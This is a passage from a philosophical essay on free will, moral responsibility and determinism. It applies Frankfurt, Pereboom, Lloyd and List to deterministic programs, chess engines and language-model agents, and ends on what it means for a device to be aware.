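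Derk Pereboom tried to avoid this dilemma with the case of Joe, who is considering an illegal tax deduction. Joe can decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurs to him, and even then he might not. A device will intervene if such a reason occurs to him, but none does, and he cheats. Nothing guaranteed his decision, since the reason could have occurred to him at any moment, but he could not have decided to be honest without triggering the device. A defender of the principle can answer that Joe had an earlier alternative if he could have thought harder about right and wrong.

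Another example, by Alfred Mele and David Robb, doesn't rely on a sign of what Jones will decide. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce a particular decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes that decision on his own at that moment. Critics object that if the process blocks every other decision, it is hard to distinguish from a process that determines the decision Jones makes.

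These cases are a good reason not to treat the principle as obvious, but they don't show that determinism is compatible with responsibility. Black's device never intervenes, whereas in a deterministic world the past actually produces Jones's vote. Fischer made this point in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). Because of this difference, an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require alternatives and still think that determinism rules out responsibility.

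Van Inwagen also has an argument that doesn't depend on whether people could have done otherwise. Its premise is that if nobody is responsible for X, and Y is an inevitable consequence of X, then nobody is responsible for Y. Nobody is responsible for the distant past or the laws of nature, and under determinism everything is an inevitable consequence of them, so nobody is responsible for anything. But suppose a saboteur starts an avalanche that buries a camp, and a melting glacier would have started one anyway a minute later. Nobody is responsible for the glacier, which made the camp's burial inevitable, but the saboteur is surely responsible for the burial. An incompatibilist can restrict the principle to cases without a backup cause. The restricted principle fits determinism better, but it looks less like a general truth and more like a restatement of incompatibilism.

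### Wanting to want something

If alternatives don't make people responsible, compatibilists have to say what does. Frankfurt's answer starts by distinguishing first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. When people do want a certain desire to move them to act, Frankfurt says that they have a second-order *volition*. He uses the term "wantons" for agents who have first-order desires but no second-order volitions.

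On Frankfurt's account, someone's will is free if they are free to have the will they want. The unwilling addict's will is not free, because he wants to act on his desire to abstain but never does. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it began to fade. His will is not free either, since the craving would move him to take the drug whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own.

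Frankfurt thinks that free will could exist in a deterministic world, since earlier events could cause someone to have exactly the will they want. To have free will in this sense, a system that updates its beliefs deterministically would have to represent its own goals, prefer that a particular one motivate its actions, and be able to make its behaviour match that preference.

This is easy to build. Suppose the betting machine has two goals, making money and satisfying curiosity, and the second leads it to keep paying to see tosses it doesn't need. An engineer adds a monitor that records which goal has been determining the machine's choices and reduces the weight of curiosity whenever it costs too much. The monitor represents the machine's goals, favours one of them and usually makes that one prevail, although it does little more than regulate curiosity as a thermostat regulates temperature.

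Frankfurt could answer that a person has to be critically aware of their own will, and that the monitor is not aware of anything. But his theory doesn't explain what this awareness adds. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a related objection about people: second-order desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should represent what the person really wants when first-order desires don't. Frankfurt replies that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises about whether they want to want it. That is a fair description of what commitment feels like, but hypnosis could make someone equally decisive.

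For Frankfurt, updating on reasons is neither enough for free will nor strictly necessary. A wanton addict may reason very well about how to get the drug, but lacks free will because he has no second-order volitions. Conversely, Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. His account also doesn't fully explain why children are less responsible than adults. A six-year-old who bites her nails may have a second-order volition, wanting her desire to stop to overcome her urge to bite, but she is not yet as responsible as an adult.

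### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the example of Sally, who is learning to drive in a car with two sets of controls. She steers to the right, but if she had tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have taken over and steered right. She has no control over whether the car goes right, but she still guides it there. Fischer and Ravizza call this "guidance control" and argue that it is enough for responsibility.

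Guidance control depends on the mechanism that actually produces the action, which is ordinarily the person's own deliberation. To test whether the mechanism responds to reasons, we imagine it operating in the same way while the reasons change. For example, we ask whether Jones's deliberation would have led him to choose the Democrat if he had learned that the Republican candidate was a crook. We ignore what Black's device would have done next, because the device is a different mechanism. A deterministic mechanism can pass this test, since the test concerns what it would do with different inputs.

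Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism that produces an action to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and to be capable of acting on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise. They don't require people to act on every good reason, because then nobody would be responsible for acting badly. But requiring the capacity to act on only one reason may be too weak. Mele describes a man so afraid of going outside that he would miss his daughter's wedding, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. He can respond to one reason, yet it seems wrong to blame him for missing the wedding.

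Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism has to be the agent's own. In their account, people take responsibility for the mechanisms they act on by coming to see, as they grow up, that their choices have effects in the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices.

Updating on evidence falls well short of this. The coin counter responds perfectly to evidence about the coin, but evidence is a reason to believe something, and the counter never acts on its beliefs. The betting machine responds to reasons for acting, but only to financial ones. It would place a bet even if winning would ruin somebody, because its update function has no input for that information.

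To meet the conditions in full, a deterministic updater would need to respond to many kinds of reasons, including other people's interests, in what it does as well as what it predicts. It would also need to represent itself as the source of its actions and as something that others can fairly hold to account. An engineer can test the program that handles refund requests by restoring its state, adding the fact that the customer was in hospital when the deadline passed, and checking whether it now pays. If it responds sensibly to a wide range of such changes, it meets much of the first condition. But if its answer also changes when the customer leaves out a comma, we can't understand the pattern as a response to reasons.

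The last requirement is harder to test. A language model can say that it accepts responsibility for a refund, but it has learned from many people saying such things. The statement would be stronger evidence if the model's picture of itself also affected what it did without being asked, for example by leading it to correct an earlier mistake.

### Manipulation and design

Someone else could arrange for an agent to meet all of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes such cases as a problem for both Frankfurt's and Fischer's accounts. Pereboom's version has four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, acts in character, wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and would have responded to different reasons. The table adds a rough counterpart for a machine.

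| Case | What determines Plum's decision | Counterpart for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain | Engineers alter its internal activity while it works |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly | Programmers give it a goal before it first runs |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly to reason selfishly | Trainers reward some of its answers and not others |
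| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world, with nobody planning the result | Its state and inputs lead to a result nobody intended |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation for this is that in all four cases Plum's decision comes from causes beyond his control.

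Mele's zygote argument involves only one intervention. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows everything about her deterministic universe and uses this knowledge to assemble a zygote in a woman, atom by atom, so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled, and nobody ever interferes with him again. If he isn't responsible for what he does, it is hard to see why anyone else in a deterministic universe would be.

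Compatibilists reply to the manipulation argument in two ways. In a soft-line reply, they agree that the manipulated agent is not responsible, but say the manipulation took away something ordinary people have. In a hard-line reply, they deny that the agent lacks responsibility.

The soft-line reply works best against Case 1. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that Plum, as described there, isn't even acting intentionally. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, concludes that Pereboom's argument, not compatibilism, is untenable. Pereboom responded to such criticism by changing the case so that the neuroscientists interfere only briefly, making Plum more selfish just before he starts to think. This preserves Plum's agency but makes it less obvious that he isn't responsible, because hunger and bad news can also make people more selfish,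 and we don't usually excuse murder on those grounds.

Fischer draws the line between the first two cases. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer accepts that Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where other people initially designed him but then left him alone. This implies that having a designer doesn't in itself prevent a machine from being responsible.

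Some soft-liners hold instead that nobody can be responsible for an action if another agent intentionally determined it. On this view, Ernie is not responsible. But suppose that lightning had produced exactly the same zygote by accident. This second Ernie would have the same thoughts and live the same life as the first. Oddly, only the second would be responsible, because the first was created with an intention that neither of them knew about.

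A compatibilist therefore has good reason to take the hard line about Ernie, as McKenna (2014) does about Plum in *Resisting the manipulation argument*. McKenna admits that judging a radically manipulated person unfree is attractive, but he starts from Case 4. If it isn't clear that an ordinary person in a deterministic world lacks responsibility, and the cases don't differ in any relevant way, then it isn't clear that Plum lacks it in Case 1 either. Pereboom can reply that our judgement about Case 1 is firmer than our judgement about Case 4, which is in dispute. I doubt that the cases alone can settle this, since the same chain of similarities supports an inference in either direction.

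Anyone who takes the hard line should accept that a machine could be responsible for what its designers built it to do, if it met every condition that adults meet. This would not excuse the designers. Frankfurt imagines two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Each may be fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible. He says the same of an addict and the person who deliberately got him addicted.

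### Scepticism about free will

Sceptics deny that anyone has free will. Hard determinists think that determinism is true and rules free will out, while hard incompatibilists think that indeterminism wouldn't make us free either. Sceptics are a minority among philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 59 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 percent libertarianism, and 11 percent the view that there is no free will. Philosophy Break's *Compatibilism* exaggerates when it says that the "vast majority" of those in the PhilPapers survey are compatibilists.

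Galen Strawson argues, without assuming determinism, that true responsibility is impossible because nobody can create themselves. He reasons that you do what you do because of the way you are, so to be truly responsible for what you do, you would have to be truly responsible for the way you are, at least in some important mental respects. You could be responsible for that only if you had chosen it, and your choice would have depended on the way you were earlier. You would have to be responsible for that too, and so on back to before you could choose anything.

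The weak point in Strawson's argument is the premise that responsibility for an action requires responsibility for the character behind it. When we ask whether a thief is to blame, we want to know whether he knew what he was doing and could control himself, not whether he made his own character from nothing. Strawson can reply that he means an ultimate kind of responsibility, which would make it fair to reward people in heaven or punish them in hell. A compatibilist can concede that nobody has that kind and still defend the more modest kind that courts and friends rely on.

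Pereboom also targets a specific kind of responsibility, the kind that would make people deserve blame or punishment simply because they knowingly did wrong, apart from any good that blaming or punishing them might do. He thinks agent causation could in principle provide the control this responsibility requires, but that we have no good evidence for it. He doesn't deny that people deliberate, act for reasons and improve when others reason with them. He would let society detain dangerous criminals for much the same reason that it quarantines people with dangerous infections, who don't deserve to lose their freedom either.

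Gregg Caruso defends a similar position in his 2026 book *How to Live Well Without Free Will*. The physicist Sean Carroll introduces the book in a podcast interview, *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* (Carroll, 2026). He explains that it is about how people who give up the idea of free will can still have love and friendship and make good choices. Caruso accepts that people make choices, and he isn't against enforcing the law, but he rejects the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, which affects how we should enforce it. Carroll, who has discussed the subject with him before, thinks they disagree about some of the terms but very little about the substance.

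A compatibilist and a sceptic may describe Kurt's theft in exactly the same way, and both may want him to apologise and buy John another lunch. They still disagree about whether Kurt deserves John's resentment if it helps no one, and this disagreement is moral as well as verbal.

Sceptics can treat machines in much the same way. An engineer who corrects the refund program after it wrongly turns down a customer does so to change how it handles later requests, and nobody has to decide whether it deserves the correction. Sceptics think the same is true of correcting a person, except that a person can understand the reasons for the correction and can suffer from it.

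## Alternatives and choice in a deterministic program

People who doubt that free will exists usually still accept that people make choices. A deterministic chess program seems to make choices too, although its state and the position on the board determine its next move. Suppose it is choosing between three moves, though real programs compare dozens and look much further ahead. For each move, it finds the opponent's best reply and scores the resulting position in pawns.

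| Move | Opponent's best reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Bishop takes queen | −8 |
| Knight to the centre | Pawn attacks knight | +0.3 |
| Castle | A quiet move | +0.4 |

The program castles. To score the capture, it had to set up a position without its queen, and that position will never appear on the board. Scoring the capture still affected the choice, because if the bishop had not been guarding the pawn, the capture would have scored +1 and the program would have played it. A full explanation of why it castled therefore has to include moves it was never going to make.

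When the program works out what would follow from the capture, it uses the rules of chess and ignores the rule by which it selects its own moves. If it included that rule, it could prove that it will not take the pawn. In elementary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the program could then prove that taking the pawn wins the game, even if the capture is a bad move. To deliberate, it needs a model in which every legal move can happen, even though it will make only one of them.

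Gary Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, calls machines that make choices in a reasonable sense of the word, including people, "choice machines". He argues that such choices can occur in a fully deterministic universe.

A choice machine differs from a machine that maps situations straight to actions. A chess program of the second kind would look up each position in a table and play the move listed there. If someone had copied the table from the searching program's decisions, the two programs would play identical games. But the table doesn't record what would have happened after the capture. If a new rule made taking a pawn with the queen an immediate win, an engineer could add the rule to the searching program and it would take the pawn on its next turn, whereas the table program would keep castling until someone rewrote its table.

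Many systems fall in between. The Q-learner at the two betting tables compares stored values for its moves but has no representation of where those moves lead.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In the essay *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the feeling that we could do something is what searching through possible actions feels like from the inside. A planning program starts by labelling its basic actions "reachable", then gives the same label to whatever those actions would lead to. If it can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, it labels the broken window as reachable too. It has to do this before choosing whether to throw the rock, because if it left out every action it wasn't going to choose, it would have nothing to compare. It uses a separate label for states it has ruled out.

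*Seq Rerun Possibility and Could-ness*, a short summary of Yudkowsky's essay, gives the example of a man who rescues a child from a burning orphanage and then says he could have left the child there. Some series of actions would have left the child inside, and the rescuer's own decision-making had labelled that outcome as reachable. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the rescuer could have done this given exactly the same past. He thinks choosing doesn't require it, and that a choice is as real as a calculator's addition.

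This account explains well why a deterministic planner would have a use for the word "could", but it explains less well what people are able to do. Lehrer's man with the aversion to red sweets knows that if he reached into the bowl, he would get one, so his planning should label the sweet as reachable. Yet he can't bring himself to take it. The label records what would follow from an action, so it has the same weakness as the older view that you can do whatever you would do if you chose to.

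### Predictions that reach the chooser

While the chess program is still searching, it doesn't contain the information that it will castle. In "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960), the physicist Donald MacKay argued that a person's choice is open in a deeper sense than this, even if the brain is deterministic.

Suppose a scientist knows the exact state of your brain and calculates that you will have porridge rather than prunes for breakfast. If she keeps quiet, she will be right. If she tells you and you believe her, your brain changes, and her calculation may not apply because it was for a brain that hadn't heard the prediction. She could look for a prediction that would still come true if you believed it. But if you then refused to believe it, your brain would be in yet another state, which her calculation didn't cover. So there is no prediction that you would be right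 to accept and also wrong to reject. By contrast, a scientist who predicts that you will sneeze may be right whatever you think about it.

After seven heads and three tails, the betting machine bets on heads. Suppose an engineer adds an input for predictions and a rule that the machine must do the opposite of any prediction it receives.

| Prediction the machine receives | Its bet |
|---|---|
| None | Heads |
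| "You will bet on heads" | Tails |
| "You will bet on tails" | Heads |

Nobody can give this machine a true prediction of what it will do. The machine is still deterministic, and anyone who knows its program can predict its behavior correctly as long as they keep the prediction from it.

MacKay was right that the chooser is not simply missing a fact that everyone else has, because believing what the silent scientist believed would have put the chooser in a different state. However, his argument is about what a chooser is bound to believe, and it is hard to see how that could give someone the ability to do otherwise. The original betting machine has no input for predictions, so an accurate prediction holds whatever anyone tells it. If MacKay's kind of openness were enough for free will, the engineer could have given the machine free will by adding one wire to input predictions.

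### No general shortcut to a decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) draws on computer science and describes his results as a mathematically precise version of MacKay's suggestion. He models a decider as a program that receives a question and either answers yes or no or never finishes.

Lloyd's first result follows from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). It follows that no program can determine, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision, let alone which one. This result depends on allowing deciders unlimited time. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) points out that if we set a time limit and treat a failure to answer in time as a no, one program can predict every decision.

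Lloyd's second result is that this program must sometimes be slower than the decider. Suppose a program called Forecaster could always report a decider's answer within the decider's time limit. We could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Forecaster to predict Contrary's own answer and then gives the opposite one. Forecaster must therefore be wrong about Contrary or take too long. The same reasoning applies when a decider tries to forecast itself, and Lloyd concludes that simulating your own decision process is less efficient than going through it.

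The theorem rules out a method that is quick for every decider, but particular deciders can still have shortcuts. A machine might calculate a million digits of pi before each bet and then bet on whichever side has come up more often. Anyone who looks at the totals can predict the bet long before the machine makes it. Lloyd sometimes states his result more strongly, as if predicting any decision took at least as much work as making it. His own lunches suggest that some decisions are easier to predict than to make. For years he studied the menu at the same restaurant in Santa Fe and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew exactly what he would order.

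The theorem is also about the number of computation steps, not the time they take. A faster computer could run a copy of the chess program and output the move while the original was still searching.

Lloyd suggests four questions that a system can ask itself to find out whether it is likely to believe that it has free will:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
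3. Can I at least partly simulate my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system passes if it can truthfully answer yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth. The thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system meets the criteria, since it allocates memory and processing time to itself as well as to other programs, although he doesn't think this makes it conscious. But a phone can meet the criteria without having any opinion about free will. At most, the test identifies systems that would have a reason to think their choices were open.

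### Ignorance and ability

Not knowing what will happen is different from being able to bring about more than one thing. A student waiting for an exam result may not know whether she passed, but she no longer has a choice about it. A prisoner who doesn't realise that his door is locked can deliberate about leaving, but he can't leave. Conversely, List knows before he reaches the restaurant that he will order a soft drink, and this doesn't seem to deprive him of the choice. So not knowing what you will decide isn't enough to give you alternatives, and it probably isn't necessary either. Lloyd says that compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain an illusion.

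*Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024) describes the remaining worry that, if determinism is true, reasoning can end in only one way, so nothing seems to be at stake when we weigh our options. Evans defends the philosopher Jenann Ismael's reply that the laws of nature don't force our actions on us. Ismael regards the laws as patterns in what happens, and our actions contribute to those patterns. She adds that creatures able to represent the world can act on their own deliberation instead of reacting directly to their surroundings.

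Ismael's reply, like Chrysippus's answer to the Lazy Argument, shows that deliberation is not pointless. But the chess program could not have made a different move from exactly the same state. Someone who thinks that free will requires real alternatives needs another sense of "possible", and Christian List has worked one out in detail.

### List's three conditions

According to List, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which acts on beliefs and goals. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning its beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does.

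List explains causal control with the example of raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. His intention causes the action, in the sense he needs, if two things are true:

- If he had not had the intention, he would not have raised his arm.
- If he had had the same intention in other similar circumstances, he would still have raised it.

The betting machine shows why List looks for causes among mental states and not among exact physical ones. After seven heads and three tails, it bets on heads. Its forecast that heads is more likely passes both tests, because the machine would not have bet on heads without that forecast, and would still have done so if different tosses had led to the same forecast. The exact totals fail the first test, because the machine would also have bet on heads after eight heads and three tails. List makes the same point about people when he says that the precise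 state of every neuron is too specific to be what made the difference.

List's case for alternative possibilities starts from how we explain what agents do. Political scientists who explain a vote assume that the voter could pick any of several parties, evaluated them and chose one on that basis. Economists make similar assumptions about shoppers. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adds that introducing or removing an option can change what a theory predicts even if nobody chooses that option. This would be hard to understand if the option had never been available in any sense.

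He then argues that we should accept the existence of whatever our best theories of human behaviour can't do without, just as we believe in electrons because our best physics refers to them. He calls this an indispensability argument in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. A critic could reply that options are only a convenient fiction, but List thinks the same reply would count against beliefs and desires, which physics doesn't mention either.

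### One macrostate, two futures

All this would be in vain if determinism made it contradictory to say that an agent has alternatives. List uses a formal model to show that it doesn't. A history is a complete sequence of states over time. A set of possible histories is deterministic if any two that agree up to some moment are the same throughout:

if h and h′ agree up to time t, then h = h′

An event is possible at a given moment if it happens in at least one history that matches the actual one up to that moment.

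The same world can have a fine description and a coarse one. A complete physical description gives its microstate, and a description of the agent's psychology and visible surroundings gives its macrostate. Every microstate belongs to one macrostate, but many microstates can belong to the same one. The smallest useful example has two microstates, 1 and 2, which both belong to macrostate A:

1 → L

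2 → R

Suppose a coarse state A includes two microstates. Microstate 1 always leads to action L, and microstate 2 always leads to action R. The fine description is deterministic because each microstate has only one future. The coarse description doesn't distinguish between the microstates, so it includes one history from A to L and another from A to R. Both actions are therefore possible for an agent in A.

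Suppose that castling and the knight move both score 0.4, and that the chess program breaks ties with an internal counter, castling if the counter is odd and moving the knight if it is even. A description that includes only the position, the goal of winning and the scores is consistent with either move, but adding the counter leaves only one.

The model shows that physical determinism is logically consistent with openness at a higher level, but not that any particular agent's choices are open in this way. List accepts that he would be wrong about people if psychology turned out to be deterministic, so that someone's character, beliefs and desires left only one possible action. He thinks this is unlikely, because genes, upbringing and similar factors explain only part of the variation in what people do.

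Programs are a harder case for him. If castling scores 0.4 and the knight move 0.3 instead of tying, every microstate with those scores leads to castling, so even the coarse description allows only one move. On the formal definition, a program that always plays the best-scoring move has alternatives only when moves tie for the best score.

List might answer by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it, a distinction he uses against the objection that an open choice would be a fluke. In List's view, Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his convictions, so refusing was the only course he could fully endorse. This is reasonable for people, who sometimes act against their own preferences. But no microstate leads the faultless program to make a worse move, so none of its possible histories includes one. List's model would therefore not count the knight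 move as possible, although decision theory would include it among the program's options.

### Coins, locks and the consequence argument

A tossed coin is open in the same way as the agent in macrostate A. Its speed and spin may settle how it lands, but if we say only that someone tossed it, heads and tails both remain possible. List points out that his model can show how chance emerges in a deterministic world. He can deny that the coin has free will because it is not an agent and has no intentions that make a difference. That answer is adequate, but it means that openness contributes little to the explanation of free will. A voter differs from a coin in having agency and control, which most compatibilists already accepted.

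An incompatibilist can also run the consequence argument again with microstates. Suppose that the agent is in microstate 1:

1. Nobody has a choice about the fact that the agent is in microstate 1.
2. Nobody has a choice about the fact that microstate 1 leads to L.
3. So nobody has a choice about L.

List answers that this confuses two levels, because having a choice is a matter for psychology and microstates are for physics. He supports this with the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account, on which "can" always means "can, in view of" something. People can't fly in view of their anatomy, but they can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport. When we say that Brutus could have decided not to murder Caesar, we mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle in Rome.

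Several critics think the lower level still matters. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) argues that physical determinism does make it impossible for an agent to do otherwise. He uses a simple probabilistic model based on assumptions to which he says List is committed. The two-state example illustrates this worry. If the two microstates are equally likely, the probability of R given A is 1/2, but given A and microstate 1 it is zero.

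Peck argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List still relies on the hypothetical kind of possibility he meant to avoid. In the example, R is possible for an agent in microstate 1 only in that R would have happened if A had been realised differently. List rejected the conditional analysis of "could have done otherwise", but his own view may also depend on a conditional.

*Compatibilist libertarianism* argues that physical information can bear directly on what is possible for an agent. For example, a woman is deciding whether to leave a room, but a speck of dust has jammed the lock. No description of her psychology and visible surroundings mentions the dust, so leaving is possible at that level of detail, even though she can't leave. List could reply that a good theory of agency has to include the jammed lock, because it would stop her if she tried the door. This seems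 right, but then the coarse description must include every obstacle, however small. An incompatibilist will say that her brain's microstate is another obstacle if it guarantees that she won't try.

List can answer that a jammed lock would stop her from leaving if she tried, whereas a brain state that leads her to stay is part of how she decides. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, and the distinction is one a court would want to know about. But the answer will not persuade anyone who thinks a real alternative must be available given exactly the same past.

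### Programs that List leaves out

List attributes free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behavior clearly better than not doing so. This excludes thermostats, because we can explain them perfectly well as switches. Without this requirement, the conditions for free will look easy enough to meet that a thermostat may have it. Its "belief" that the room is cold makes the difference to whether the heating comes on, so it passes the test for control about as well as the committee member does.

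List says the same of a chess computer, which we could describe as a rule that takes each position to a unique next one. This is less convincing, because nobody could write out that rule for every position in chess, and the obvious short version is that the program makes the move with the highest score. List admits in a footnote that a rule stated this way may not eliminate choice. Dennett used a chess computer to show why we need the intentional stance.

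The exclusion therefore seems to depend on how well we can explain a system without mentioning goals. It would be strange if a chess program had free will only until an engineer found a short description of its workings. List replies that how we explain a system is only evidence of whether it has free will, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. If the engineer's description were better, it would show that the program had never had free will.

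This answers the charge that free will is in the eye of the beholder, but it makes the standard of evidence important, and List has changed how he states that standard. In his late 2024 draft, viewing a system as an agent with choices and control had to be "explanatorily indispensable". In the 2025 version, he asks for "good explanatory reasons", which sounds easier to satisfy, although he still requires a clear advantage when he discusses the chess computer. He also says that higher-level phenomena don't go away when we learn how they arise. A full account of the program's circuits should therefore not count against its having goals, any more than a full account of our neurons would count against our having them.

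List accepts that a sufficiently complex AI system would have free will. He attributes free will to the whole system that makes the choices, not to the computer it runs on, just as we attribute it to a person, not a brain. He holds that a system that acts only when prompted could have free will while it is working, and he compares its idle periods to an animal's hibernation.

### Two agents built on language models

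The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied List's conditions to two such systems in a 2025 paper, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* One system, Voyager, uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. The other, Spitenik, is a fictional assassin drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*.

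ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold* summarises how Martela argued for each condition:

- **Agency:** the systems pursue goals in a way that nobody can explain without attributing intentions to them.
- **Alternatives:** they face real options and make different choices in similar situations.
- **Control:** their goals and intentions appear to guide their actions, and an observer who ignored this could not predict what they do.

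Martela concedes that generative AI agents have less freedom than people over their overall purposes, but he considers this a difference of degree. He concludes that they have "functional" free will, which he contrasts with "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List rejects the contrast because he thinks it makes functional free will sound second-rate, when free will was never a physical property.

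The case that Voyager has agency and control is fairly good. An engineer could test it further by restoring the system to an earlier state, replacing the goal in its plan and checking whether its actions change as List's two conditions require. Spitenik adds little evidence, because anyone inventing a thought experiment can give a drone any abilities they like.

The argument for alternatives is weaker. A system may choose differently in similar situations because the situations differ slightly, but a machine with a lookup table would do that too. It may also choose differently because its language model draws words at random. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such random variation is neither choice nor authorship. This is right, for the same reason that a random draw didn't make the refund program's decision its own. Keshet also denies that reasons guide a language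 model's outputs at all, which is harder to accept because the flight recommender's internal picture of a user had some effect on what it recommended.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, accepts his three conditions as necessary but denies that they are sufficient. *The Pragmatist Approach* distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What it requires |
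|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly without human intervention at the time |
| Strong free will | Also being able to revise ultimate goals on the basis of values |
| Moral responsibility | Also being sensitive to norms and able to reflect on reasons |

It places current AI systems at the first level and argues that List mistakes this level for free will. It also warns that developers could escape blame by saying the system made the decision. But free will in a machine would not excuse its makers. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela said that we blame a dog for attacking a child and still hold its owner responsible, and that developers are likewise mainly responsible for an AI drone.

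Part of the disagreement is about words, since List also says that moral responsibility requires more than his three conditions. The critique is unfair to him when it says that he treats descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals as mere summaries. He holds that beliefs and goals are real and that they, rather than the exact physical states beneath them, make the difference to an action.

The critique's more substantial claim is that revising ultimate goals requires phenomenal consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, on the grounds that nobody can care about values without feeling anything. It cites experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. Those experiments show how people apply the term, but people could be wrong about what free will requires. A charity feels nothing itself, yet one founded to fight a particular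 disease may take up another after a vaccine has nearly eliminated the first. The critique's defenders can reply that the new goal came from the charity's members, who do have feelings. They would still have to explain why a system without such members could not weigh its values and change its goals.

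## Whether threshold devices can be aware

People who think that free will requires feelings often assume that machines have none. A common reason is that a machine only compares numbers with thresholds. A thermostat compares a temperature with the ends of its target range, and a motion-sensitive light compares a sensor's signal with a fixed level. It seems absurd to call either device aware, and a bigger machine may seem to differ only in making more comparisons. This argument is hard to assess, partly because "aware" has several meanings.

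### Four meanings of "aware"

In the weakest sense, a system is aware of any condition it responds to. A motion-sensor light in a hall is aware in this sense of anything warm that crosses the hall, whether a burglar or a cat.

Access requires more, because the information has to be available for many uses. Someone who notices a burglar can hide, phone the police or describe his face a year later, but the light can only come on. A system may also monitor itself by representing some of its own states, as you do when you notice that you are getting tired. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a person who sees a burglar in the hall. Whether there is anything it is like to be the light is a separate question.

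The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) lists reacting to stimuli, reporting mental states and having access to one's own internal states among the things people associate with consciousness. He calls the problems of explaining them "easy" because the usual methods of science should eventually solve them. The hard problem is explaining why any of this comes with experience.

Access and experience may also occur separately in people. In an example from the philosopher Ned Block, you are deep in conversation when you realise a drill has been pounding outside for some time. Block thinks you experienced the sound all along but gained access to it only when you noticed it. Others would say you did not consciously hear it until then.

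The thermostat and the light both respond to a condition, but each uses its information for a single purpose, so they have access in a very thin sense at most. Neither monitors itself. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) nevertheless credited a thermostat with the goal that the room should be OK and with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. In his view, the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heating is on and does not believe that it believes anything. McCarthy explains awareness as belief in certain sentences, so his account implies that the thermostat is aware of the cold but not of itself.

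He would even say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so may help a repairer. That is a good reason for the repairer to talk this way, but the thermostat's state no longer controls anything, so it has lost the little access it had.

A heating fault in McCarthy's house shows what self-monitoring would add to a simple control system. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he wondered whether a thermostat mistakenly believed they were cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. The system could not represent this failure, whereas a more advanced one would know whether its actions had worked and report when they hadn't.

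Self-monitoring also comes in different kinds. For McCarthy, the most primitive is the ability to observe or control certain facts about oneself, such as the positions of one's joints, nearly all the time. A more sophisticated system has a term for itself as one object among others, or treats itself as one actor among others, and the most sophisticated attributes beliefs and wants to itself. Simple monitoring is easy to implement. McCarthy mentions operating systems that check every few minutes whether their own code has changed, and few people would take that as a sign of experience.

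### What it might be like to be a thermostat

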